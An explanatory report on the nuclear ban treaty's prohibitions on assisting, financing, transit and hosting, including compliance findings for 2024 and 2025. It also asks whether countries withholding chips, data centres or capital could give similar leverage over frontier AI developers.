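# The nuclear ban treaty's prohibitions on assistance and hosting, and whether refusal could give similar leverage over frontier AI

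## What is the nuclear ban treaty, and what do frontier AI projects need from other countries?

Countries that join the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) promise never to develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. A United Nations conference adopted the treaty in July 2017, and it came into force in January 2021. It is the only global treaty that bans these weapons outright, and so far no country that has them has joined.

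Article 1 of the treaty, which the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints, also covers other countries' weapons. A member may not assist, encourage or induce anyone, in any way, to do something that the treaty prohibits. Nor may it allow anyone to station, install or deploy nuclear weapons on its territory or in any place under its control. Lawyers disagree about how much help counts as assistance, including whether a bank loan or a warship's passage does. The idea behind both bans is that a country without nuclear weapons may still have an airfield, a port or a pension fund that is useful to another country's nuclear forces, and can refuse to provide it.

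Countries without a leading AI company may face a similar choice. A few developers, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable AI systems, using chips, electricity and money that come partly from abroad. A government that thinks such a project is dangerous could decline to help.

### How the treaty came about

The TPNW grew out of impatience with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The NPT recognises five countries as nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) and commits its members, in Article VI, to negotiate towards disarmament. By 2010 many of the other members had concluded that the five were not honouring this commitment. Norway, Mexico and Austria then hosted three conferences on what a nuclear explosion does to people, in Oslo in March 2013, Nayarit in February 2014 and Vienna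 in December 2014. They chose this subject because discussions of military balance favour the countries that have the weapons, whereas burns, fallout and collapsed hospitals concern every country.

*The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance*, a fact sheet from the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, lists the votes that followed. In 2015 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 135 to 12, with 33 abstentions, to set up a working group on disarmament talks. In December 2016 the full Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to open negotiations on a ban. The negotiators adopted the text on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to one, with one abstention.

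That last vote was nearly unanimous only because most opponents had stayed away. The nuclear-armed states boycotted the talks. The Netherlands, a NATO member, took part and cast the only vote against; Singapore abstained. The absent governments argued that a ban would distract from other disarmament work and might weaken the NPT by letting states choose whichever treaty suited them. The ban's supporters, all of them NPT members, reject this. They argue that the NPT leaves a legal gap because it never expressly outlaws the weapons, and that the new treaty fills it.

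Norway hosted the first of the three conferences but never joined the treaty. Brown (2026), in *An Analysis of the TPNW's Implementation and Potential for Impact*, attributes this to Norway's NATO membership and its reliance on American nuclear weapons for protection. NATO's governments collectively rejected the treaty in 2017.

### Who has joined, and who has not

Nine states, the possessors, have nuclear weapons: the five that the NPT recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. All other states are non-possessors. Some of these, usually called umbrella states, rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for their defence. The *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026*, Norwegian People's Aid's annual survey of how every country's conduct compares with the TPNW, counts 33 umbrella states: 29 in Europe, plus Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea. Belarus relies on Russia, and the other 32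 rely on the United States.

No nuclear-armed state or NATO member has signed or joined the TPNW, but most of the world's countries have. On 30 November 2026, Khalilur Rahman, president of the UN General Assembly, counted 75 States Parties, which are legally bound by the treaty, and 26 signatories that had yet to ratify it (UN News, in allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'*, 2026).

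Other published counts differ, partly because they are older and partly because states can join in two ways. Most sign first and ratify later, but a state can also accede in one step without signing. The Japanese disarmament campaigner 川崎 (2026), in *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます*, reports that as of 6 September 2026, 95 states had signed, 70 of those had ratified, and five more had acceded. That makes 75 States Parties and 25 states that had signed but not ratified, and one further signature since then would account for Rahman's 26. Adding the 95 signatures to the number of States Parties would count 70 states twice. Brown makes a similar mistake by describing all 95 as states that have signed but not yet joined.

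Support for the treaty varies widely by region. Norwegian People's Aid finds that every African state is either in the treaty or votes for it at the UN, and nearly three-quarters of the states in the Americas are full parties. Europe has five full parties (Austria, Ireland, Malta, San Marino and the Holy See), and 33 of its 47 states voted against the treaty in the General Assembly in 2025.

The TPNW works partly by refusal, but the countries whose refusal a nuclear-armed state would notice soonest have largely stayed out of it. The same survey found seven states hosting foreign nuclear weapons in 2025: Belarus, Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Türkiye and the United Kingdom, which also has its own. It found 38 states assisting with another country's nuclear weapons, though it defines assistance broadly enough to include a government's endorsement of nuclear doctrine, and a stricter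 definition would shorten the list. None of the states on either list belongs to the TPNW. The survey counts 152 of the world's 197 states as already behaving as the treaty demands, so most members did not have to change their behaviour when they joined.

### The First Review Conference

The treaty calls for a conference after its first five years in force to review how it is working and what progress its members have made. The first review conference met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Its president was Xolisa Mabhongo, an ambassador of South Africa, which once built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. According to Africanews, his tasks for the week were to strengthen the way members carry out the treaty, help the victims of nuclear use and testing, clean up contaminated land, and agree on practical priorities for the next review cycle.

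Much of the review concerned the Vienna Action Plan, a list of 50 steps that members adopted at their first meeting in 2022. Some steps are about recruiting new members, while others concern a possible trust fund for victims or how inspectors would check that a nuclear-armed state had destroyed its arsenal if it ever joined.

Delegates to the nuclear ban treaty's review conference expected to adopt an outcome document on the last day, according to 洞口 (2026), *核廃絶前進の転換点に/核禁条約再検討会議が開幕*, a report in the Japanese Communist Party's daily newspaper. They had not adopted one as of 3 December, so it is too early to tell what the treaty's members have agreed about assistance or hosting.

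Press accounts of the opening days give little sign that either subject was prominent, and they mention neither financing nor transit. VietnamPlus reports that delegations raised the modernisation of arsenals, the growing role of nuclear deterrence, the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems, verification, and aid for victims. The closest reported comment came from a South Korean peace group, which called for an end to the American nuclear umbrella over Korea (洞口, 2026, *人類は今、瀬戸際/核禁条約再検討会議 各国・市民討論/被団協代表が発言*). Japan, the only country to have suffered nuclear attack and itself an umbrella state, did not attend even as an observer.

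This may be a reasonable focus for a week-long conference. Before it began, Brown argued that members can plausibly do more in the short to medium term on the duties towards victims and damaged land than on the prohibition itself, which no nuclear-armed state has yet accepted. Members could set up a trust fund with only their own money and agreement.

The Arms Control Association is friendly to the treaty but criticized its results. Its statement to the delegates, *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), credited the treaty with reinforcing norms against nuclear threats, testing and the sharing of weapons among allies, but said that the TPNW "has not put adequate pressure on the nuclear weapon states" to disarm. The association recommended that members press for five things, including a freeze on the size of arsenals and new talks between Washington and Moscow,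 whose last treaty limiting long-range weapons expired in February 2026. All five are diplomatic demands that don't involve members withholding anything.

### What a frontier AI project needs

A frontier AI project is an effort to train and run the most capable AI models of its time. A model that was at the frontier two years ago is ordinary now, and a project that stops buying better equipment soon no longer qualifies.

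A frontier AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of numbers called weights. Training finds good values for them. The developer has the model predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text and other data, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, repeating this an immense number of times. In later stages the model attempts tasks such as writing software or solving mathematical problems, and its scores guide further adjustments. The processing power used for training is called compute. Training runs for weeks or months, and the chips must constantly exchange results, so developers usually put very large numbers of them in one site, or in a few sites with fast links between them.

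Running a model, which engineers call inference, means using the finished weights to answer a question or carry out a job. Each request occupies only a small group of chips for a short time, so an operator can spread the work over many sites in many countries and move it if one closes. But the service needs chips and electricity for as long as it runs, and it needs more as it gains users and tasks get longer.

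The difference matters to anyone thinking of refusing. Training ends in a file, and the developer can copy that file across a border in far less time than it took to make. A country that denies a site for training has to do so before the file exists. A country that stops a model from running on its soil can act at any time, but the operator may simply send the work elsewhere. (The two activities also overlap more than they once did, since the later stages of training consist largely of running the model over and over and grading what it produces.)

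Both activities need chips, data centres and capital. The chips are specialised processors that only a few companies can design and even fewer can manufacture. Data centres house the chips and need land, permits, cooling and above all a large, steady supply of electricity. A country that lets a foreign developer run data centres on its territory is hosting in a sense close to that of a country that lets another station nuclear weapons there. Developers need capital because they have to pay for chips and buildings long before they recover the money from customers, and some of it comes from foreign investors and state funds. Skilled people and data matter too, but a government cannot easily withhold them from a project abroad.

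Leading AI developers depend on foreign suppliers more for some inputs than for others, and most clearly for chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most advanced chips, and it prints their finest circuits with machines from the Dutch company ASML. So the Netherlands, which cast the only vote against the nuclear ban treaty and hosts American nuclear bombs, also has one of the AI industry's most important suppliers.

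### Leverage, and the two questions

Leverage is the ability to change what another actor does by withholding something it needs or wants. Suppose a band rehearses every week in a hall, and the owner, after complaints from the neighbours, tells the band to play more quietly or leave. If it is the only hall in town, the band will probably turn the volume down. If there are five others at the same rent, the band will move and play as loudly as before. The owner has the same right to refuse in both cases, but the threat is likely to make the band quieter only in the first. There are also cases in between, where the other halls are more expensive, too far away to reach by bus, or run by owners who have heard the same complaints and agreed among themselves to refuse the band.

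Two questions follow, and the first is what effect refusal has had so far on the nuclear-armed states. Norwegian People's Aid estimates that the warheads available for military use rose from 9,272 in 2017, when the treaty was adopted, to 9,745 at the beginning of 2026. This rise doesn't show that refusal had no effect, because nobody knows how the arsenals would have grown without the treaty, and a refusal can move a weapon, delay it or make it more expensive without reducing the total. Norwegian People's Aid also holds that each new member adds to the political pressure, even though no nuclear-armed state has joined. The Arms Control Association finds the pressure inadequate so far, which could also be true.

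Whether refusal could affect a frontier AI project as much as a nuclear weapons programme, or more, depends on how many other sellers there are for each input and how quickly the developer could switch to them. AI developers buy much of what they need on a world market, while most nuclear-armed states make their warheads at home. That could give other countries more leverage over AI, but a world market also gives developers other sellers to turn to.

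## What do the bans on assistance and hosting forbid, and do they cover financing and transit?

Article 1(1)(e) of the TPNW bans members from assisting, encouraging or inducing anyone to do what the treaty forbids, including countries that have not joined. The United States has not joined, so it breaks no TPNW promise when it builds a warhead, but a member that helped to build it would break its own. The ban also covers help to rebel groups and terrorists, according to Rietiker and Mohr (2018) in *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, a commentary for an association of Swiss lawyers who favour disarmament.

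The treaty, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, sets up no court or inspectorate to decide what counts as assistance. Article 11 only requires members that disagree about the treaty's meaning to consult each other, and lets their regular meetings offer to mediate. Article 16 forbids reservations, the exemptions that states often claim when they join a treaty, so a country could not, for example, join and exempt an air base where it keeps an ally's bombs.

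The most detailed reading of the bans is in the *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor*, published by Norwegian People's Aid, a non-governmental organisation whose interpretation does not bind states. Austria's foreign ministry paid for the 2026 edition, and the contributors include staff of ICAN, the campaign that won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize for its work on the treaty. The contributors therefore want the treaty to succeed, but they do not always choose the widest reading, and some of the treaty's other supporters interpret it more broadly on financing and deterrence.

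### What counts as assistance

Norwegian People's Aid applies four tests for prohibited assistance. The conduct must help to cause a forbidden act. It must contribute significantly to that act, even if the act could have happened without it. The government must know that its conduct would have this effect in the ordinary course of events. The forbidden act must be under way or near in time, because nobody can assist something that is only a theoretical possibility.

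Suppose a member lets a factory export guidance parts for a nuclear missile that another country is producing, knowing where the parts will go, and they make the missile fly better. On this reading, the government has assisted production. It cannot defend itself by saying that a rival factory abroad would have filled the order, so the duty to refuse holds even where refusal would give no leverage. Wanting only the export earnings is no defense either, because the test is what the government knew. If the factory had sold a box of ordinary bolts that ended up in a missile silo, the contribution would be too small to count.

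Assistance can be money, equipment, expert advice, the loan of scientists, or conventional military support for a nuclear bombing mission. A government can also breach the ban by failing to stop someone when it should have.

Encouragement means trying to persuade someone to carry out or continue a forbidden act, whether or not the attempt succeeds. A minister's speech could be enough, and so could a government's approval of an alliance document that praises nuclear deterrence. Norwegian People's Aid treats the encouragement as continuing until the government withdraws it or later events supersede it. Inducement is narrower because it requires offering something in return. A government that offered to buy an ally's fighter aircraft if the ally kept its warheads would be both inducing and encouraging possession.

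Material help breaches the treaty only if it is significant, whereas an endorsement breaches it even if it changes nothing. A sceptic could reasonably object that this treats a small ally's signature on a communiqué as seriously as a factory that makes missile parts. Norwegian People's Aid replies that allies' endorsements help to make nuclear weapons seem necessary and acceptable, so they matter even when no single one is decisive.

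Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2019* (2019) listed 11 states as assisting prohibited activity and, separately, 34 as encouraging or inducing it, with some states on both lists. Recent editions give one combined total, on the ground that the legal effect is the same whichever part of the ban a state contravenes.

### Companies and their governments

Governments rarely make missile parts themselves. According to Norwegian People's Aid, a state is responsible under international law when a company operating there develops, produces or maintains key components of a nuclear weapon. If the company works through a joint venture, responsibility may also extend to every state where a participating company has its headquarters or runs the relevant division or plant.

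The European aerospace company Airbus shows how widely responsibility for a company's nuclear work can extend. Its defence arm owns half of ArianeGroup, which maintains and modernises France's submarine-launched nuclear missiles, and 37.5 per cent of MBDA, which makes France's air-launched ones. Norwegian People's Aid holds Germany responsible because the defence arm has its headquarters there, the Netherlands because the parent company does, and Spain because Airbus has an office there. None of the three belongs to the TPNW, so none is in breach, but each would have to address Airbus's nuclear work if it joined.

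Other lawyers might object that, under the general rules of international law, a government is not ordinarily responsible for a private company's acts unless it directs or controls the company. Article 5 of the treaty gives the argument a stronger basis. It obliges each member to prevent and suppress forbidden activity by anyone under its jurisdiction, with criminal penalties where appropriate, so the government would be at fault for its own failure to stop the company.

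Only Ireland and Niue have passed acts specifically to implement the treaty. Ireland's 2019 act makes anyone who assists, encourages or induces an offence criminally responsible, with penalties up to life imprisonment, and Niue's 2021 act sets a maximum of ten years. In at least 20 other member states the treaty became domestic law automatically on ratification, so company lawyers there have to judge from its wording which contracts are crimes.

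### Could an ally of a nuclear-armed state join?

On the day the negotiators adopted the treaty, the United States, Britain and France issued a joint statement, quoted by Rietiker and Mohr, declaring that joining "is incompatible with the policy of nuclear deterrence". Norwegian People's Aid says a state can join and stay in an alliance with a nuclear-armed state. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the joint statement is about relying on nuclear weapons, while Norwegian People's Aid is addressing alliance membership. NATO's founding treaty does not mention nuclear weapons.

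An ally that joined the treaty could still plan, exercise and fight with conventional forces alongside its nuclear-armed partners. It would have to stop taking part in nuclear planning and exercises, and refuse to endorse new alliance language supporting nuclear weapons. Norwegian People's Aid suggests adding a footnote to alliance documents stating that the country does not support the possession or use of nuclear weapons on its behalf. NATO members have added dissenting footnotes to other passages before.

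An ally's past statements are a smaller obstacle. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The prohibition on assistance, encouragement, or inducement*, the project's online guide to Article 1(1)(e), says only that signing and ratifying would arguably cancel a NATO member's earlier endorsements. The Monitor's 2026 edition states this without the hedge.

Some countries would have to give up much more than others to comply with the treaty. Iceland conflicts with the assistance ban by endorsing nuclear doctrine and taking part in nuclear planning, and it could stop both without moving any aircraft. Norway would also have to keep its aircraft out of NATO's annual nuclear strike exercise, Steadfast Noon, and out of the support missions practiced there. Germany would have to make seven changes, including removing American bombs.

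Rietiker and Mohr point out that the TPNW has no clause on military cooperation with countries that have not joined, unlike the Convention on Cluster Munitions, a 2008 treaty against bombs that scatter smaller bombs. An ally would therefore have to rely on interpretation when its pilots flew beside an American bomber that might or might not have a nuclear role that day. The Italian parliament showed similar unease in September 2017, when it passed a motion asking the government to explore joining in a way compatible with Italy's NATO obligations and the positions of its allies.

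### Seeking help and hosting weapons

Article 1(1)(f) forbids members to seek or receive help with any act the treaty bans, so a member breaks it by asking for help even if none arrives. The NPT also forbids states without nuclear weapons to seek or receive help, but only with manufacturing them. The TPNW's ban extends to asking an ally to station nuclear weapons on a country's soil. Norwegian People's Aid therefore counts Poland, whose president repeated his call for American nuclear weapons in March 2025, among the states whose conduct conflicts with the ban.

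The list grew from seven states in 2023, by the count in the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The prohibition on seeking or receiving assistance*, to twelve in 2025. The twelve include Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Türkiye, which already hosted American bombs in 2023 but were not on that year's list. The 2026 edition cites the American support they receive for keeping the weapons, including upgraded versions of the bomb. Part of the increase may therefore come from how the researchers classify conduct rather than from new conduct by these governments.

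Article 1(1)(g) bans members from letting anyone station, install or deploy nuclear weapons on their territory or on land they occupy abroad, lawfully or not. The NPT, by contrast, does not formally forbid its five nuclear-weapon states from keeping weapons in other countries as long as they retain control of them, and American bombs remain in Europe on that basis. Many states think the practice damages non-proliferation, and its legality under the NPT has long been disputed.

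A country with foreign nuclear weapons on its soil may join the treaty first and remove them afterwards. Article 4(4) requires it to ensure their removal as soon as possible, and within a limit that the members set at 90 days at their first meeting in 2022. The treaty takes effect for a new member 90 days after the state deposits its ratification with the UN, so a host government would have about six months from the deposit to have the weapons removed. It would also have to declare to the UN Secretary-General that they were gone.

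The host state is responsible for meeting the removal deadline. It can end its permission for the weapons on its own, but it needs the owner's cooperation to get them out in time. The United States, for example, keeps custody of its bombs in Europe and would have to fly them out.

### Does the treaty forbid financing?

The word "financing" does not appear in the prohibitions. Rietiker and Mohr report that this disappointed campaigners and some states, and argue that the ban on assisting, encouraging and inducing implicitly covers financing.

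Norwegian People's Aid agrees only in part. It counts a loan or credit line earmarked for making warheads as assistance, because the money directly funds a forbidden act. It also counts a shareholding in a warhead maker if it is large enough to control the company or influence its management. It does not consider an ordinary purchase of shares unlawful in itself, though it considers all such investment contrary to the treaty's purpose. That is a moral and political judgement, and it does not imply that every shareholder's country has broken the law. These rules apply to private banks, other financial institutions and individuals as well as to governments.

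When Cuba joined the treaty, it declared more broadly that financing any activity forbidden to members is itself forbidden under Article 1(1)(e). This is evidence of how one member understands the treaty, but it does not bind the others. The declaration also leaves open what "financing" includes. A bank loan for a warhead plant clearly counts, but buying the plant owner's shares from another investor is arguable because the company receives no new money.

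The other main argument comes from the Convention on Cluster Munitions. That treaty also bans assistance without mentioning money, and the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor records that lawyers and governments widely consider the ban to cover financing. If the same kind of clause covers investment in cluster bombs, it is odd to read it more narrowly for nuclear weapons. The parallel is persuasive for loans but weaker for small shareholdings, because agreement on the cluster munitions ban is not universal and the negotiators of 2017 could have named financing to settle the question. Members could still do so by amendment, which needs a two-thirds majority to pass and binds only the states that then ratify it.

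Even on the narrower reading, it is hard to say how large a shareholding must be to count. Norwegian People's Aid sets no percentage, because influence depends on who else owns shares and on national company law. At the end of 2024 Germany owned 10.82 per cent of Airbus and Spain 4.08 per cent, and the organisation treats both stakes as significant. Airbus's own rules cap any shareholder at 15 per cent, so Germany's stake is among the largest possible. Spain's stake is less obviously significant. Airbus owns half of ArianeGroup, the company that maintains the French missiles, so Spain's indirect share of that company is about 2 per cent. If that is significant, many private funds would have to review their holdings.

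### Does it forbid transit?

Transit is the passage of a weapon through a country on its way elsewhere, by ship, aircraft or lorry. Some delegations to the 2017 conference wanted the treaty to list transit among the forbidden acts, but the adopted text does not.

The treaty's silence on transit can be read to mean that a ship which passes through a member's waters and leaves is not stationed, installed or deployed there, so the hosting ban does not apply. The ban on assistance may still forbid transit, because opening ports and airspace to nuclear-armed ships and aircraft makes it easier for their owner to keep them ready for use, which could count as assisting possession.

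The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The prohibition on allowing stationing, installation, or deployment* takes a middle position on transit. It accepts that the treaty does not expressly ban transit, but considers that a member may breach both the hosting ban and the assistance ban if a nuclear weapon enters its territory and does not leave swiftly. It estimates that a stay would probably have to last at least 72 hours to count as deployment in normal circumstances, and less at a moment of high tension. Deployment does not require an agreement or any building work. The treaty itself sets no such time limit.

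Some members ban transit in their national law, whether or not the treaty does. Austria's constitutional act of 1999, Mongolia's law of 2000 and a Cambodian law of 2009 all ban transporting nuclear weapons on their territory. All three predate the TPNW, so they show what these governments want at home but not how they read Article 1. Ireland's parliament wrote its act with the treaty in mind. The act bans stationing, installing and deploying nuclear weapons but does not list transport. It does make it an offence to possess a nuclear weapon anywhere under Irish jurisdiction, including at sea and in the air, which could in effect ban transport too.

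Any rule on transit would be hard to apply, because a government often cannot find out whether a visiting warship carries nuclear weapons. Britain's defence ministry, for example, says that longstanding British and NATO policy is to neither confirm nor deny that nuclear weapons are at a given location.

### Which states acted against the bans in 2024 and 2025

Norwegian People's Aid found that all 99 members and signatories complied with every ban in 2025. It listed 38 other states whose conduct conflicted with the ban on assistance: the 33 umbrella states, four possessors (France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the Marshall Islands. The possessors are listed because they help one another and their allies. The United Kingdom and France, for instance, cooperate on maintaining their warheads under a 2010 treaty.

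The organisation sorts the umbrella states' conduct into seven kinds:

| Conduct in 2025 | Umbrella states | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsing nuclear doctrine | 33 | Australia's 2024 defence strategy relies on American nuclear deterrence |
| Taking part in nuclear planning | 33 | Finland and Sweden now sit on NATO's Nuclear Planning Group |
| Providing forces or equipment | 15 | Greece keeps aircraft for a reserve nuclear role |
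| Joining nuclear strike exercises | 13 | Belarus rehearsed launches with Russia |
| Supporting nuclear forces on the ground | 6 | Belgium helps to secure the base that holds American bombs |
| Allowing companies to make key components | 5 | A Belarusian company builds launch vehicles for a Russian missile |
| Owning or financing the makers | 4 | Italy owns 30.2 per cent of Leonardo, a part-owner of MBDA |

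Seventeen of the 33 countries appear only in the first two rows. Their governments offer endorsement and help with nuclear planning, but the researchers found no involvement through equipment, exercises, bases or money. A definition limited to material help would exclude them. The evidence on planning is also uneven. Norwegian People's Aid counts Australia among the planners but acknowledges that Australia has no formal consultations on nuclear planning with the United States. But military secrecy probably hides some conduct that belongs in the table.

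Nobody outside government has confirmed that foreign warheads were present in 2025 in Belarus or the United Kingdom, two of the seven states on the hosting list. The list includes them because Russia has deployed nuclear-capable missiles in Belarus and a British air base is undergoing work for the return of American bombs. It is debatable whether preparations alone would breach Article 1(1)(g), since the clause prohibits allowing weapons to be there. Seeking the weapons would breach Article 1(1)(f) in any case.

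The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor found that one member, Kazakhstan, contravened the ban on assistance in 2024, as did 39 states outside the treaty. Kazakhstan gave up the nuclear weapons it inherited from the Soviet Union, belongs to a Central Asian nuclear-weapon-free zone, and leads the treaty's work on helping victims jointly with Kiribati. But it also leases Sary-Shagan, a test site the Soviet Union set up in 1956, to Russia under a long-term agreement. In April 2024 Russia fired an intercontinental ballistic missile, of a kind built to carry nuclear warheads, towards the site.

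In the researchers' view, Kazakhstan breached the treaty by allowing Russia to use the range to test a missile for nuclear weapons, because this assisted the development and possession of such weapons. They do not consider the lease or the range itself a breach. Norwegian People's Aid had warned in 2019, before the treaty came into force, that Kazakhstan would need to exercise due diligence to ensure that such testing ended.

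For 2025 the organisation found Kazakhstan compliant again, because no Russian missile appears to have landed there that year. The finding reflects Russia's conduct rather than any announced change in the lease. Russia has been building another range at Severo-Yeniseysky in Siberia, which could replace Sary-Shagan but does not appear to have been used yet.

The number of states in conflict with the assistance ban therefore fell from 40 in 2024 to 38 in 2025. Kazakhstan dropped out because no missile arrived, and Armenia because it had suspended its participation in the Russian-led alliance after a quarrel over Russia's failure to defend it. Neither change was made to comply with the treaty.

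### Four acts put to the tests

If a bank in a member state lends money to a contractor on condition that it spends the loan on a new warhead, the loan is assistance and the government would have to stop it, because the money pays for the work, the bank knows what the work is, and production is starting. The size of the loan might matter in borderline cases, but a loan large enough to be worth earmarking will usually be a significant contribution. A general loan to the same contractor, which also makes airliners, is much less clear, because the bank can say that it paid for the airliners. But the contractor could then use its other income for warheads, so the two loans may differ mainly in their paperwork.

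A saver in the same country who puts a few hundred euros into an index fund has not assisted warhead production, even though the fund buys shares in every large company on a stock exchange, including the contractor. The fund generally buys those shares from other investors, so the contractor receives nothing directly, and the saver's tiny stake gives no say in what the company does. The saver could learn from the fund's list of holdings that warhead production is under way, but knowledge alone is not enough. The fund manager, who pools the money of millions of savers, may hold several per cent of the company, which is close to the Spanish government's position in Airbus.

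A missile test range passes all four tests when someone uses it to test a nuclear missile. The missile needs somewhere to land, the flight shows whether it works, the host government has agreed to the use, and the development programme is in progress. This holds even if the missile's owner has other places to aim at. Between launches, or if the owner tests only conventional missiles, there is nothing to assist. The United States fired unarmed intercontinental missiles towards Kwajalein Atoll in the Marshall Islands three times in 2025. The Marshall Islands is therefore in the same position as Kazakhstan was in 2024, except that it has not joined the treaty. If it joined, those tests would have to stop.

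In the last case, a foreign warship asks to spend two days in a member's port to take on fuel and food. If it carries no nuclear weapons, neither ban applies. If it does, the visit is shorter than the 72 hours that the researchers would normally expect for deployment, although two days could be enough in a crisis. Supplying the fuel raises the separate question of assistance. Norwegian People's Aid considers that significant support for a vessel designed specifically for nuclear weapons, such as a ballistic-missile submarine, would probably be assistance with possession. For ships and aircraft that can carry either kind of weapon, it presumes no nuclear role unless the purpose of the visit is clearly nuclear.

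The captain will not tell the port authority what is on board, so the authority has to judge by the type of vessel and the state of world affairs. To be certain of complying with the treaty, a government would have to refuse every ship that might be carrying nuclear weapons, including many that are not.

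## How could refusing to help put pressure on a state that keeps its weapons?

The idea that a ban could work without the nuclear-armed states is older than the treaty. The British campaign group Article 36 argued for it in *Banning nuclear weapons without the nuclear armed states* (2013), while admitting that it seems "counterintuitive". The group expected a ban to make nuclear weapons more shameful to own, harder to fit into military alliances and less attractive to investors. The nuclear-armed states could not veto such a treaty, because it could be adopted without their votes. Article 36 did not expect them to change their policies immediately.

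On 20 September 2017, the day the treaty opened for signature, NATO's governments replied that a ban which "will not engage any state actually possessing nuclear weapons" would not be effective and would not reduce arsenals.

Refusing to help can put pressure on a nuclear-armed state through its supplies, alliances, contractors or reputation. These kinds of pressure fail for different reasons, so a refusal that doesn't affect a state's supplies may still hurt its reputation.

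### Withholding something the possessor cannot replace

The simplest way is for a country to withhold something the state's weapons programme needs. If the state cannot get it elsewhere, the programme stalls, and the state either gives way or does without. This is most likely to fail because the state may find another source.

Suppose a project needs an amount D, all suppliers together offer S, and the refusers withhold s. The project can still get S − s, so it runs short only if S − s is less than D.

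Suppose a possessor needs three sites for radar stations and ten countries each offer one. If seven countries refuse, the possessor can still build all three stations. If an eighth refuses, the possessor is one site short. The refusers have to withdraw more than the spare supply, S − D, which is the ten sites offered minus the three needed, or seven. If only one country had a suitable site and the possessor needed it, that country could cause a shortfall alone.

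The first seven countries to refuse lose the rent and gain nothing, while the three that remain can charge more. Each government would therefore prefer to wait until seven others have refused. A treaty can help because its members promise together and each can see who else has promised.

S and D can also change in response to a refusal. Higher rents may tempt an eleventh host, or the possessor's engineers may redesign the system to need only two stations. S also includes the possessor's own territory and factories. Most nuclear-armed states make their warheads at home, so their own supply covers all of D for warheads and no foreign refusal can create a shortfall. They depend more on other countries for particular components, air bases and test ranges.

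A shortfall also lasts only until the nuclear-armed state finds a substitute. If Kazakhstan closed its Sary-Shagan range to Russian nuclear missiles, the effect would depend largely on how soon Russia could use the new range it is building in Siberia.

A state can keep using the parts it already has after a supplier refuses to sell more. Suppose a foreign firm stops selling a valve that missiles need, and the state has 60 in store and uses ten a year, enough for six years. If its own engineers need nine years to learn to make the valve, there is a three-year shortage, but if they need only four, there is none. Warheads last for decades, so stopping the supply of new parts mostly affects the future arsenal. One exception is tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that many warheads contain. Half of it decays in about twelve years, so the state has to keep replacing it.

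Hosting is different because the state that owns the weapons uses it every day. A host that withdraws permission affects weapons that already exist, although the owner can move them elsewhere and keep them.

### What refusing costs the refuser

Refusal works only if the refuser can bear the consequences for longer than the nuclear-armed state can do without the help. The refuser may lose rent and export orders, and the nuclear-armed state may retaliate by cutting trade, aid or military protection.

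The United States has put at least diplomatic pressure on countries that joined the treaty. *U.S. urges countries to withdraw from U.N. treaty banning nuclear weapons* (2020), an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times, describes an American letter to governments that had ratified, which said they had "made a strategic error" and should withdraw. The quoted passages contain no threat of a penalty. Three more states ratified within days, bringing the total to the 50 needed for the treaty to come into force.

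Countries that rely on American protection have more to lose. *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW)*, a chronology from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American research group, notes that Australia discussed signing the treaty in early 2024 but that American preferences might complicate the decision.

The treaty makes a refusal hard to reverse. Under Article 17, which the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* reprints, a member that wants to leave must explain which extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, and then wait twelve months. If it is in an armed conflict at that point, it stays in the treaty until the conflict is over. This can protect a small country, since its ministers can truthfully tell a nuclear-armed state that they cannot quickly reopen a base.

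But the treaty also limits what its members can bargain for. Its prohibitions apply "never under any circumstances", so a member cannot offer to host a possessor's bombers again if the possessor halves its arsenal. A possessor that makes a partial concession gains nothing from a TPNW member, which must keep refusing until the weapons are gone.

### Raising the price of keeping weapons abroad

Refusal can put pressure on a state that still has enough sites and suppliers if those that remain are worse. The state then has to use a more distant base or a more expensive supplier, so it pays more or accepts a weaker force, and it may eventually decide that the weapons are not worth the expense. Article 36 (2014) argued that a ban on assistance could make keeping nuclear weapons more expensive and politically harder. In a 2013 briefing, the group had hoped that members would also close their ports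 and territory to nuclear weapons in transit, but the treaty does not list transit among its prohibitions.

It is hard to make a state disarm by refusing to help it. A government that sees nuclear weapons as its last protection against invasion will give up a great deal to keep them, and losing a foreign base would seldom change its mind. Refusal is more likely to change where the weapons are, as may happen when a country turns away nuclear-armed ships, which New Zealand did in the 1980s.

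Moving weapons does not always help. Bombs removed from a reluctant democracy might go to a more willing host closer to a likely war, or the state that owns them might rely more on submarines, which are harder for other states to track. But a closed base is no longer a target, and the host country may care more about that than about the size of the arsenal.

### Dividing an alliance

If even one ally of a nuclear-armed state joins the treaty, it can no longer host bombs or help plan nuclear strikes, so the nuclear-armed state has to leave it out of that work or persuade others to take it over. Voters in neighbouring countries then ask why their governments still take part, and the alliance may come to rely less on nuclear weapons. Article 36 thought a ban on assistance would matter even to countries outside the treaty, by "making nuclear weapons problematic rather than normal" in their relations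 with treaty members.

The American government shared some of this expectation. ICAN's *US pressured NATO states to vote no to a ban* (2016) describes an American paper that warned NATO allies about a ban's military consequences a week before a UN committee voted on whether to start negotiations. Every NATO member voted no except the Netherlands, which abstained because its parliament supported a ban. The resolution still passed by 123 votes to 38. ICAN infers that the American government expected a ban to have a significant effect even if no nuclear-armed state joined. The inference is reasonable, but a warning meant to win votes may exaggerate the danger.

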